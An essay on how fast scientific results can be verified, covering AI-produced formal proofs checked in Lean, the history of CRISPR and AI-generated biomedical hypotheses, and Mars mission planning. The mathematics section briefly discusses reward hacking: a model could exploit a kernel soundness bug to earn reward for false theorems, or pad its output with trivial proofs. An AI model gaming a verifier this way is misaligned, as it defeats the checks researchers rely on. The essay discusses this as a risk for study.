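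Until recently, the slow part of verifying a proof by computer was translating it into a form the computer could check. Hales says that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human labour and was some 500,000 lines long. In 2026, Anthropic's models produced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Mathematics has become much easier to verify, partly because AI systems now do the translation.

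### The results of autumn 2026

On 6 October, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture that one of its models had found. The conjecture concerns optimisation problems with no known fast way to find the best answer, so people use fast methods that come close. It implies that for many of these problems, even slightly beating the standard approximation is NP-hard, meaning that a fast way to do it would also solve a huge class of other problems that have no known fast solution. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, considered the proof's construction completely new.

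On 20 November, Levent Alpöge and Claude followed with the Riemann hypothesis. In six papers dated 4 December, an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which said that any space that matches the four-dimensional sphere continuously also matches it smoothly. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (December 2026) describes the counterexamples, which are called "exotic" spheres. Lean has checked the main result.

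The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeta function, which encodes the distribution of the prime numbers. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that all its other zeros are complex numbers with real part 1/2. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, explains that this would give the best possible bound on how much the number of primes below a given size can differ from its expected value.

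Alpöge, a number theorist who works at Anthropic, played a large part in choosing the approach. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he started with an easier version of the problem, then steered Claude towards a setting where he hoped to combine two ideas. He says Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end. He published a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean code, but no paper explaining the proof.

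A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof was correct. The volunteers had confirmed four things:

1. The statement is the right one. It comes from Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory have vetted it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and got the same exported proof.
3. The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two independent programs compared them.
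4. The proof is valid. Lean's kernel and several independent checkers, in different programming languages, accepted it.

Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, logged many of these checks. The proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, with no extra assumptions. One checker, nanoda, took about 28 minutes to check the whole proof on a large computer, and another, con-leche, took 3 minutes and 15 seconds. A third at first failed to finish five of the 175,187 files because they exceeded its default step limit, but accepted them once Sutherland raised the limit.

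### A false proof that passed

The volunteers used several checkers because any one of them might have a bug. In July 2026, two checkers, Lean's kernel and nanoda, had accepted the same false proof, an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture published by Ramana Kumar. The conjecture is that if you start from any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1.

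De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that the kernel failed to check one part of certain complicated definitions, so an invalid expression could get through. Nanoda did check that part, but Kumar had used a week-old version with an unrelated bug, and the proof happened to exploit both bugs. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the same bug would have let someone "prove" any statement. Lean's developers released a fix within an hour of his report.

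A bug like this would be a serious problem in training because this systematic error could earn a model full reward for any false theorem. Breitner (2026) says in *Riemann con leche* that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without explicit instructions. That is reassuring, but Lean's developers did not want to depend on it.

Independent checkers offer some protection. Just after the Collatz episode, Paulson (2026) wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that he knew of no case in which one had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that an OpenAI researcher had used an AI system to find more bugs in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. By October, Lean came with four additional checkers, as de Moura (2026) describes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*. One of these, Con-leche, has a formal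 proof that it cannot accept a contradiction, provided that standard set theory is consistent. Claude wrote both the checker and its proof under Breitner's close supervision.

The repair was quick partly because the fault was easy to recognise. A checker that accepts a contradiction is indisputably broken. There is no equally decisive way to show that a judge of research proposals overrates long reference lists.

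### What the results imply about other work

The three autumn results were part of a much larger increase in solved problems. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been solved in six months. That is more than were solved from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four.

djbinder found no evidence that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, where a system can search for a single object that breaks a conjecture without developing a general argument. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports a similar share, 78 out of 372, for OpenAI's October release, which included the Unique Games proof. The two counts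 probably overlap, so they are not independent evidence.

Difficulty still matters. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 open problems and included 372 of them, about 9%, in the release. It described 63% of those 372 as fully solved. But a low success rate is much less of a problem when someone can reliably discard the failures.

Only 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof, so formal checking cannot explain the entire release. People and models can also check an ordinary written proof line by line, though less reliably. Within days of the release, OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others. Xena notes that none of the three withdrawn papers had Lean code.

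This shows that difficulty and depth alone do not stop AI systems. If they turn out to be poor at choosing research directions, the difficulty of the task won't be enough to explain why. The lack of a reliable check is one possible explanation, but mathematics also has the advantages of abundant text and no need for physical experiments.

Mathematical text is abundant. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open models from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, lists 4.46 terabytes of mathematical training data, nearly as much as its 5.29 terabytes of web and question-answering text. However, this abundance partly depends on the check. The mathematical data consists of solutions, rewrites and dialogues, and the developers used models to generate a large part of their overall training text. When a verifier can filter out wrong answers, developers can make as much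 good practice material as they can afford. Formal proofs written by people are also fairly scarce. Mathlib has about 2.5 million lines, so the original Riemann proof was roughly seven times as long as the library. Practice against a checker therefore probably mattered a good deal for writing formal proofs, although the mathematical ideas may still have come from ordinary text.

The point about experiments is harder to answer, because a model can try out a mathematical idea using only computing power. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that each OpenAI result cost between $100 and $1,000. Wei himself thinks progress has been much faster in the digital world than in the physical one because iteration is faster. If AI does worse at biology than at mathematics, slow experiments could explain the difference even if every result were easy to judge. Writing novels is a better test of whether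 the check matters. It requires no laboratory work and there is plenty of text to learn from, but readers disagree about which novels are good.

### What the check leaves out

A proof checker confirms that a proof supports a particular statement, but someone still has to check that it is the right statement. According to a Xena post, about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code have code that does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never said it did. Another example is the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that the AI company Axiom has formalised. Its statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate ones.

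The checker also doesn't measure whether a theorem was worth proving. Lean would accept a valid proof that 1,000,001 is odd just as it would accept a valid proof of the Riemann hypothesis. A model rewarded equally for every valid proof could do very well by producing many trivial ones.

In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, objected to treating solved problems as the goal. Their declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), which Terence Tao posted on his blog, accepts that AI can solve major open problems but calls problem solving "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. KIberblick's *25 Fields-Medaillen gegen das Benchmark-Rennen* (2026) summarises their reasoning that famous problems were useful milestones because whoever solved one had usually found a new method.

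An AI proof can meet the formal standard without giving people that understanding. TheHigherGeometer (2026) quotes Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, about a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems, which OpenAI's model had solved. He found it so unintelligible that as a journal editor he would have thrown it away. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind disagrees with the medallists, arguing that mathematicians' idea of understanding has always changed and that some human proofs are already too long for any one person to absorb.

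This dispute is mostly about what mathematics is for, and less about what AI systems can't do. Aaronson expects that mathematicians who understood the new ideas could do many new things with them, but he notes that people could also leave the understanding and applying to AI. A model might build on a proof that no human has followed, so automating AI research may not require human understanding of the proofs.

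Choosing problems and building theories are more relevant to that question, and neither has a proof checker. Mathematicians took generations to establish how important the Riemann hypothesis was. The models that solved famous problems in 2026 did not have to work out which problems deserved the effort. Tao, quoted in Willison (2026), worries that AI is using up good open problems faster than the field can replace them. To replace them, an AI system would need to recognise a fruitful question or a useful definition before anyone had built on it, and mathematicians often take years to find out whether they chose well.

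## Biomedical discovery: CRISPR and the wait for evidence

Unlike a mathematical proof, a result in biomedicine can take years to check. Amodei gives CRISPR as an example of a discovery that nobody can readily verify. It took 25 years to go from an unexplained pattern in bacterial DNA to a gene-editing tool, and another 11 to become an approved treatment. The decisive experiments were fairly quick, but 20 years passed before anyone ran the first one.

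### What a scorer could have known about CRISPR

Suppose an AI system had done each piece of this work, and a scorer had to reward it using only what biologists knew at the time.

In 1987, Yoshizumi Ishino and his colleagues at Osaka University reported a strange pattern in the bacterium *E. coli*. *Evo-Inspired Engineering of Radical Phenotypes and Emergent Traits* recounts that Ishino was a new postdoctoral researcher studying an enzyme gene. Near the gene, a 29-letter DNA sequence occurred five times, with a different 32-letter stretch, now called a spacer, between each copy and the next. The team could not explain the pattern, and it attracted little research interest, according to *From Origin to the Present*. A scorer at the time would have rewarded the work on the gene, which was the aim of the project, and would have had no reason to give extra credit for the repeats.

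Francisco Mojica, a doctoral student in Spain, found similar repeats in a salt-loving microbe and reported them in 1993. *The CRISPR-Cas System and Clinical Applications of CRISPR-Based Gene Editing in Hematology* describes how he found the Japanese paper by searching the literature by hand. The two organisms are only distantly related, so a perceptive scorer might have suspected that the repeats had a function and given Mojica some credit. But the repeats already had a practical use. *The CRISPR conundrum* notes that researchers used spacers to tell strains of tuberculosis bacteria apart, since spacers differ between strains. A scorer that rewarded usefulness would probably have preferred more work of that kind. One that relied on expert opinion might even have rewarded a wrong answer, because biologists at first thought the genes beside the repeats were part of a DNA repair system, as *Novel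 CRISPR–Cas Systems* explains.

Mojica's group later compared about 4,500 spacers with known DNA sequences and found matches for 88. Some matches were with viruses that infect bacteria, and the group proposed that CRISPR was an immune system that kept a record of past infections. Several prominent journals rejected the paper before another published it in February 2005. *Advances in CRISPR/Cas9* reports that two other groups made the same connection that year.

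Journal reviewers were the closest thing to a reward model at the time, and they scored this idea too low. Their doubts were understandable, since fewer than 2% of the spacers matched any known sequence. People remember this rejection because the idea turned out to be right, but journals also reject many wrong ideas, so this case doesn't show how often reviewers misjudge papers.

Good tests came soon afterwards. In 2007, Rodolphe Barrangou and colleagues altered the CRISPR region of *Streptococcus thermophilus*, a bacterium used to make yoghurt, which changed its resistance to particular viruses. In 2012, Martin Jinek and colleagues showed that a single piece of RNA could direct a CRISPR protein to cut a chosen DNA sequence, and proposed using this to edit genes. *CRISPR-Cas gene editing technology and its application prospect in medicinal plants* covers both experiments. Whether bacteria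 survive a virus and whether DNA breaks at the chosen place are yes-or-no questions, so a scorer could have rewarded both results with confidence. In November 2023, British regulators approved Casgevy, a CRISPR treatment for sickle cell disease and beta thalassaemia, two inherited blood disorders.

A model could have learned from the results of 2007 and 2012. But to reward the 1987 observation for its part in gene editing, a scorer would have had to wait 25 years and then trace the credit back through several independent groups.

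An AI system might still have shortened this history without better judgement than the biologists of the time. Comparing spacers with known viruses is a database search, and a computer can run one for every unexplained pattern in every sequenced genome, so nobody has to decide which patterns to test. Such a search would not have worked in 1987, because the databases held too few sequences, and testing everything does not work when the tests need a laboratory.

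### The stages of biomedical research

The table divides biomedical research into five stages. The times and costs are rough orders of magnitude, and they vary widely between fields.

| Stage | Check | Typical wait for a verdict | Typical cost of the check | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | None that people agree on | Years to decades | Years of researchers' time | Experts disagree, and luck affects the outcome |
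| Forming a hypothesis | Expert opinion, then an experiment | Minutes for an opinion, weeks to years for a test | Low until the test | Wrong ideas can look as plausible as right ones |
| Laboratory assay | A measurement on molecules or cells | Days to weeks | Hundreds to thousands of dollars | Cells in a dish differ from patients |
| Animal study | A comparison between groups of animals | Months | Tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars | Animals differ from people |
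| Clinical trial | A comparison between groups of patients | Years | Millions to hundreds of millions of dollars | Effects are small and patients drop out |

The last three stages can be checked, but they are slow. The first has no agreed check. A hypothesis can be only partly checked, because an experiment can test whether it is true but not whether it was worth testing.

Early-stage results come quickly, but they can be a misleading training signal. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market, although nearly all of them did well in cells and animals first. A model trained to find drugs that score well on assays would get better at that, but might improve much less at finding drugs that help patients.

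A new diet, Wei's example in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, could go almost straight to the slowest stage, a trial in people. Suppose 5% of people on an ordinary diet have a heart attack within five years, and eating only bison and broccoli would reduce this to 4%. A trial would need about 13,500 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual threshold of statistical significance. If half of the dieters went back to their old food, the difference would shrink to half a percentage point and the trial would need about 57,000 people. After five years, the researchers would have a score for one diet, whereas DeepSeek's experimental model had millions of scores to learn from.

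Researchers could measure cholesterol after six weeks instead, but that is only a proxy for health, and medical proxies have failed before. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats because this seemed likely to prevent deaths. A large trial then found that patients taking either of two such drugs died more often than those taking a placebo.

### AI-generated hypotheses

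AI systems have made the most visible progress at forming hypotheses. Google's Co-Scientist is a group of AI agents that propose, criticise and rank explanations. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) recounts a test by José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London. His team had spent most of a decade working out how a family of superbugs spreads antibiotic resistance, and had not yet published the answer. In 2024, he described the problem to Co-Scientist. Within two days it returned five ranked explanations. The first matched his team's answer, that some superbugs take tails from viruses and use them to move between host species.

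The ranking makes the result more impressive, since a long unranked list might contain the right answer by luck. But Penadés supplied the question, which may have taken years to define. He could also recognise the right answer only because his team had already done the experiments, and a laboratory without those experiments would have had five hypotheses to test.

Gary Peltz at Stanford University used Co-Scientist to look for existing drugs that could treat liver fibrosis, the scarring that leads to cirrhosis. No one yet knew which drugs would work. Peltz picked two candidates from his own reading and experience, and Co-Scientist picked three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, while two of Co-Scientist's blocked the scarring and promoted regeneration. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the system chose better than he did, because if two of the five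 drugs work, random picking would put both among the system's three 30% of the time.

Google Cloud's *Accelerating scientific breakthroughs with AI* (2026) describes another test, in which Co-Scientist proposed existing drugs for acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Laboratory experiments confirmed the predictions, but some of the credit belongs to the expert oncologists who reviewed the proposals and chose which to test. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), whose science chapter mainly covers 2025, counts three biomedical areas in which experiments had validated Co-Scientist, but says the list of experimentally confirmed AI discoveries "remains short".

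### Protein design and drug trials

Protein design is further along because laboratories can test many designs at once. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported results for small proteins designed to attach to a target. Such proteins can become drugs if, for example, they block a molecule that causes inflammation.

Using reasoning and ordinary code, GPT-6.2 designed shapes to fit the three-dimensional structures of five target proteins. Specialised biology models then supplied the amino acid sequences and selected which designs to test. The protein company Onava made 322 of the designs, and 35 of them (10.9%) bound to their targets. oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), a Japanese news report, lists 18 successful designs for the inflammation protein IL-17A but only one for TrkA, a receptor involved in pain.

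A success rate of 10.9% is useful when an assay can screen out the failures, much as OpenAI could release solutions to 9% of the open mathematics problems it tried. If every design had the same independent chance of success, a batch of 20 would have about a 90% chance of containing at least one that binds. The TrkA result suggests that a hard target would need a much larger batch.

Specialised systems may still be better at this. 凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, notes that the original paper on RFdiffusion, a protein-design model, reported a 19% success rate. The two experiments used different sets of targets, so the comparison is rough. GPT-6 models did much better at redesigning parts of proteins that already bound to a target. Of 182 new versions of the binding loops in six small antibodies, 128 (70%) bound to their target.

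OpenAI also reports results on MotifBench, a computer-scored test in which a model must design a protein around a given structural feature. The company's best internal model succeeded on 43.7% of its designs, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion. A test like this is convenient for training, but OpenAI warned in *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* that such tests of protein models are "often of limited value", because better scores may not mean better proteins in the real world.

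Binding is also only one early requirement for a drug. oaoage notes that researchers have yet to test whether the proteins avoid other targets, stay stable, have the desired biological effect and are safe.

A few drugs found with AI have reached clinical trials, but clinical evidence builds up slowly. Insilico Medicine used AI to find a new drug target for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs, and to find a molecule that acts on it, called rentosertib. *Nature Medicine* published results from a randomised trial in June 2025. After 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air than at the start, while patients on a placebo lost 20 millilitres. The trial split 71 patients into four groups of about 18 and mainly assessed safety, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. Settling that would take larger and longer trials,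 and better AI cannot shorten the follow-up time they need.

### The backlog of untested hypotheses

Faster thinking speeds up research less when experiments take longer. Meyer, in *AI accelerating scientific discovery*, recalls testing catheters that measure blood oxygen. He needed a day to design an experiment, an hour to run it and another day to analyse the results. If AI had done all the thinking instantly, he could have worked about 17 times as fast. For an experiment that needed four weeks of cell growth, removing the same two days of thinking would speed up the work by only about 7%.

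Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech looked for signs of this problem in a 2026 study of AI in science. They analysed 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models and 2,690 specialised AI models, and surveyed 637 researchers in the United States and Britain. In *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, Gamble (2026) discusses the findings with Mihai Codreanu, a Google economist who co-led the study.

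The researchers surveyed said AI saved them about seven hours a week, but 41% reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, and 44% said their main obstacle had moved to a later stage of the work. Nearly a quarter said physical experiments or data collection held them up, as did almost a third of those in the physical sciences and engineering.

Almost half of the people who saved time by using AI spent more than a quarter of that time checking its output. The share was highest in health and the life sciences, where checking can require a laboratory experiment.

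All of this is self-reported, and people often misjudge how much time a tool saves them. A growing backlog also does not necessarily mean that AI has slowed anything down, since a laboratory with more ideas than it can test is no worse off than before. The study did not measure the quality of the untested hypotheses, although Codreanu suspects that many are worth considering.

Choosing better hypotheses can partly make up for slow tests. Suppose a laboratory can test 100 hypotheses a year and 2% of them turn out to be right. If AI gave it ten times as many hypotheses of the same quality, it would still make two discoveries a year and would have a much longer queue. If AI could instead pick out hypotheses that are right 10% of the time, the laboratory would make ten discoveries a year without running more experiments. But a model would need results from the same slow tests to learn how to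 pick them.

The ideas may also be getting safer. Although most respondents thought AI had made research in their field more ambitious, about half said it encouraged safer projects in their own work. In IISc's *Fireside Chat* (2026), the institute's director, Govindan Rangarajan, offers a possible reason: training on many people's preferences averages them out. He suggests having a model learn as an apprentice to one outstanding scientist instead. A preference for safer projects could discourage work like the 1993 study of repeats in a salt-loving microbe, which was not an obvious project at the time.

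More laboratory capacity would help because robots can run more experiments in parallel, but cells would still need time to grow. Google DeepMind describes investments in automated laboratories, including $100 million from the US National Science Foundation for a network of facilities, but says such laboratories suit only some fields and are expensive to build.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, is more optimistic. At the same event as Rangarajan, he said that a new drug takes ten years on average and that AI might eventually cut this to months or even weeks. That seems possible for designing a drug. Shortening the whole process that much would require regulators to accept something much faster than today's clinical trials, such as a simulation, which researchers would first have to check against real patients.

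### The 1911 test

Once everyone accepts a discovery, it is easy to check whether a model has made it again. Hassabis has proposed a test based on this, in which a developer would train a model only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. In February 2026, Hassabis said that the systems of the time could not do it and that he thought success was still a few years away. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that by October he expected AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities within two to three years.

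Grading the answer would be fairly simple. Physicists could compare the model's equations with Einstein's, or use them to calculate the orbit of Mercury, which drifts in a way that Newton's theory could not explain.

Finding the theory would be much harder. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, points out that Mercury's orbit was the only known anomaly, and astronomers had tried to explain it by proposing an unseen planet called Vulcan. A model that looked for patterns in the data would have had little reason to give up Newton's theory. Einstein started from the conviction that the laws of physics should not favour any particular frame of reference. Zahavy, who works at Google DeepMind, thinks a language model could work out the consequences of such a principle but would need to learn from simulated physical worlds before it could come up with one.

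Another version of the test uses a cutoff of 1901 and requires the model to come up with special relativity, Einstein's earlier theory of space and time. 虎嗅网's *给 AI 一个 1901 年的世界，它能发明相对论吗？* (2026) predicts that AI would fail this too, because a model might generate many strange hypotheses but could not tell which one deserved years of work.

No experiment has yet settled these arguments about how language models work. The new construction in OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture is some evidence against them, but the proof kept the usual axioms of mathematics, while Einstein had to change the assumptions of physics.

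If a model passed the 1911 test, Zahavy's claim would be hard to defend, but what else a pass would show depends on how the test was run. If the instructions asked for a theory of gravity that treats all frames of reference alike, they would reveal which problem to work on and much of the answer. If the model made a million attempts and the examiners searched them for Einstein's equations, the examiners would be selecting the theory using knowledge that nobody had in 1915. A fairer test would require the model to choose its own problem and submit one theory. The developers would also have to keep later material out of the training data, such as a modern editor's notes in an old physics book.

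A failure would be harder to interpret. The surviving text from before 1911 is a small fraction of a modern model's training data, so a model trained only on that text might fail because it was weaker in general.

Even a clear pass would be weak evidence about biomedicine, because Einstein built his theory mainly by thinking and could check it against an orbit that astronomers had already measured. A closer test would be to train a model on what biologists knew in 2004 and ask it which unexplained features of bacterial DNA deserved study. Developers could build many such tests from past discoveries and use them for training, as some machine-learning tests are already built from published AI research. But, as with IdeaScientist's reward, a model would get no credit for proposing something more valuable than CRISPR that nobody has tried.

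## Planning a mission to Mars: many checkable parts and one late verdict

A medical trial is slow, but researchers can usually run another one. Planning a mission to Mars, another of Amodei's examples, leads to one launch and, years later, one outcome. Engineers can check much of the plan on a computer before launch, but they can't use a computer to check whether the mission has the right goals and overall design, or whether its cost and risk are worth accepting.

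### The parts of a mission plan

Fuel is one of the easiest parts to check. del Campo, Cuervo and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?*, tested AI systems on a problem from the Global Trajectory Optimisation Competition, in which teams of engineers spend about four weeks designing routes through the solar system. In this problem, each spacecraft weighs up to 3,000 kg at launch, and its electric engine expels exhaust at about 39.2 km per second. A standard formula gives the fuel it needs:

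fuel = starting mass × (1 − e^(−total change in velocity ÷ exhaust speed))

A route that needs a total velocity change of 20 km per second would use about 1,200 kg of fuel. The engine produces at most 0.6 newtons of thrust, so burning that much fuel would take about two and a half years. If the schedule allows only two years, a program can flag the conflict almost instantly.

Other parts of a plan take much longer to judge. The times in the table are rough.

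| Part of the plan | How people check it | Wait for a verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory and fuel | Equations of motion | Seconds to hours |
| Power, communications and daily schedule | Simulation of operations | Minutes to days |
| New hardware, such as a parachute | Tests on Earth, then the flight | Months to years |
| Cost and launch date | Independent reviews, then the final bill | Years |
| Organisation of the work | Reviews of progress | Years |
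| Overall design | Expert opinion, then the flight | Years to more than a decade |
| Scientific goals | Expert opinion, then the value of the results | Decades |
| Acceptable risk | None that people agree on | Possibly never |

Risk ranks last because a single outcome provides little evidence about it. A mission with a 30% chance of failure will probably succeed, and its planners will then look more careful than they were.

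### Few missions to learn from

Launch windows from Earth to Mars open about every 26 months, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Mars Sample Return Program* (2024). That makes about 46 windows a century. Several spacecraft can leave in one window, but few do. Smith (2026), in *NASA Looking for New Ways to Return Perseverance Samples From Mars*, lists nine successful American landings since 1976 and one Chinese landing, which gives mission planners very little to learn from.

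The failures can be hard to learn from too, because nobody can inspect the spacecraft. NASA's MAVEN orbiter passed behind Mars on 6 December 2025 and never regained contact. Xinhua's *NASA ends decade-long Mars mission after spacecraft loss* (2026) reports preliminary findings that the orbiter had started to spin rapidly, which disrupted its orbit and eventually drained its batteries. Six months after the loss, investigators were still looking for the root cause. This is the credit assignment problem with only one example. It is also unclear how to score the mission, since NASA designed MAVEN to last one year and it worked for more than 11.

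### Mars Sample Return

The Perseverance rover has been collecting rock samples on Mars since 2021. NASA and the European Space Agency planned to bring them back to Earth by 2033. A lander would load the samples into a container and launch it into orbit around Mars on a small rocket. A European orbiter would catch the container and carry it to Earth.

| Date of estimate | Cost to NASA | Launch dates |
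|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | $2.5–3 billion | 2026 |
| September 2022 | $5.9–6.2 billion | 2027 and 2028 |
| June 2023 (unofficial) | $7.4 billion | 2027 and 2028 |
| September 2023 (independent board) | $8–11 billion | 2030 at the earliest |

The last row comes from the Mars Sample Return Independent Review Board's *Mars Sample Return (MSR) Independent Review Board-2 Final Report* (2023), which gave the programme a "near zero probability" of being ready for its 2027 and 2028 launches. If a solar-powered lander missed the 2028 window, the planets' positions and conditions on Mars meant it would have to wait until 2035 for another in which it could collect as many samples. By then, Perseverance might no longer work.

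In April 2024, NASA (2024) asked companies and its own centres for cheaper or simpler designs. NASA Watch (2026) reports that the statement accompanying the January 2026 spending bill did not support the existing programme. NASA has ended the programme, and Smith reports that a new team will spend a year from January 2027 considering other ways to retrieve the samples.

Reviewers and Congress therefore judged the plan a failure before launch. An earlier review board had warned in 2020 that the plan was virtually impossible to carry out. It recommended launching in 2028, or possibly 2027 for the orbiter. NASA later adopted those dates, which the 2023 board found almost impossible to meet. The 2020 expert review gave a better forecast than the programme's own plan, years before any flight could have tested that plan, but its forecast was still too optimistic.

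It is also hard to tell which decisions did the most damage. The NASA Office of Inspector General found that problems with the system for catching and sterilising the container had added about $200 million and a year of delay. Replacing a European rover with two American helicopters shifted another $180 million in costs to NASA. The programme's managers gave no detailed explanation for the $1.2 billion increase between September 2022 and June 2023. The 2023 board blamed unrealistic expectations from the start and confusion about who was in charge, and noted that the team had never met in person. It estimated that alternative designs would cost $8.4–10.9 billion, so a better design might not have saved the programme.

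A cost overrun does not prove that a plan was bad. In 2009, NASA expected the James Webb Space Telescope to cost about $5 billion and launch in 2014 (NASA Office of Inspector General, 2024). It launched in December 2021 at a cost of about $10 billion and has been a great scientific success. A model rewarded for keeping to budgets and schedules might have learned to avoid missions like it.

Nobody can yet judge whether Mars Sample Return has met its scientific goal, because nobody has been able to study the samples in a laboratory on Earth. In their survey for 2023 to 2032, the US National Academies called completing the mission the highest scientific priority for NASA's robotic exploration. China plans to launch a sample-return mission, Tianwen-3, in 2028 and return samples in 2031. NASA's leaders understood in early 2024 that Tianwen-3 would collect only material within reach of its lander.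 Its success would show that a simpler plan can work, but not whether Perseverance's more carefully chosen rocks would have been worth the extra billions.

### An error that a check could have caught

The loss of the Mars Climate Orbiter began with a mistake that a computer could easily have found. NASA launched the spacecraft in December 1998. On the way to Mars, it fired its thrusters to slow the spinning wheels that controlled its orientation, and each firing nudged it slightly off course. The Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board (1999) found that software on the ground gave the strength of these nudges in pound-seconds, while the navigators' software treated the numbers as newton-seconds. The navigators therefore underestimated every nudge by a factor of 4.45, the number of newtons in a pound of force. The firings also happened 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators had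 expected.

The navigators planned for the spacecraft to pass 226 km above Mars on 23 September 1999. Later calculations put its altitude at 57 km, below the minimum of about 80 km that it could have survived.

The spacecraft had been calculating the effect of each firing in the correct units and sending the results to Earth, but the navigators did not know this until long after launch. In April 1999, they noticed something wrong with the ground data and tried to resolve it by email instead of filing a formal problem report. About an hour before the spacecraft was due to enter orbit, they estimated that it might pass as low as 110 km. The team discussed an emergency course correction but had not prepared for one. They found the unit error six days after losing the spacecraft.

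The NASA Jet Propulsion Laboratory's *Mars Climate Orbiter Team Finds Likely Cause of Loss* quotes the lab's director, Edward Stone, on the "inability to recognize and correct this simple error". The investigators listed eight contributing causes, including too few navigators, poor communication and the apparent lack of an end-to-end test of the ground software. An automatic unit check would have taken little effort, but someone had to think of running it. AI systems could help a lot with this kind of problem, because they can compare every file with its specification, no matter how many there are.

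### What AI systems have planned

On 8 and 10 December 2025, Perseverance drove along routes that Claude had planned. A signal takes about twenty minutes to reach Mars, so human drivers cannot steer the rover live. They normally study images of the terrain and send the rover a list of waypoints to follow.

For these drives, engineers gave Claude images from orbit, data on slopes and information from years of driving the rover. JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) reports that the model identified hazards such as boulder fields and sand ripples, then generated a continuous path with waypoints. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that Claude built the path from ten-metre segments, criticised and revised its own work, and wrote the commands in the rover's programming language.

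The engineers ran the commands through a virtual copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables. They also reviewed the route themselves and made minor changes. Ground-level photographs, which Claude had not seen, showed the sand ripples on both sides of one narrow corridor more clearly, so the drivers planned that stretch more precisely. Perseverance drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 metres on the second. The engineers estimate that using Claude this way will halve the time it takes to plan a route.

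These were real drives on Mars, but two is a small sample. The rover can also steer around obstacles between waypoints, which may have made up for any weaknesses in the route. Route planning is one of the more checkable parts of a mission, since engineers use a simulator every day and soon find out how each drive went. Mistakes can still be permanent, as in 2009, when an earlier rover, Spirit, drove into a sand trap and never got out.

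Designing a whole campaign of flights has proved harder. In the competition problem that del Campo and colleagues used, the task is to plan how a fleet of ships will mine asteroids over 15 years, with 60,000 possible targets. The competition's official checker rejected every solution from the AI systems, so the researchers also had Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, grade the strategies against 26 yes-or-no criteria written by experts who had worked on the problem. The average score rose from 9.3 to 17.2 over two years of model releases. Confused units were one reason the solutions failed. The same kind of mistake led to the loss of the Mars Climate Orbiter, but here it wasted only some computing time.

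The models apparently did better at strategy, which is hard to verify, than at the easily verified calculations. The two scores are not comparable, so this does not show that Wei's law is wrong. A strategy could earn points by mentioning the right considerations, and the judge could not check whether it would have worked. The models tested, which went up to Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, were also old by late 2026.

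Newer models did much better on smaller problems. In *AstroAgentBench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave five AI systems two hours for each of 35 planning problems, such as scheduling satellite photographs and designing groups of satellites. A program checked whether each plan was feasible, then scored its value. Two of the systems, using GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6, produced feasible plans for all 35. On four of the seven types of problem, the best AI system scored higher than the best specialised solver.

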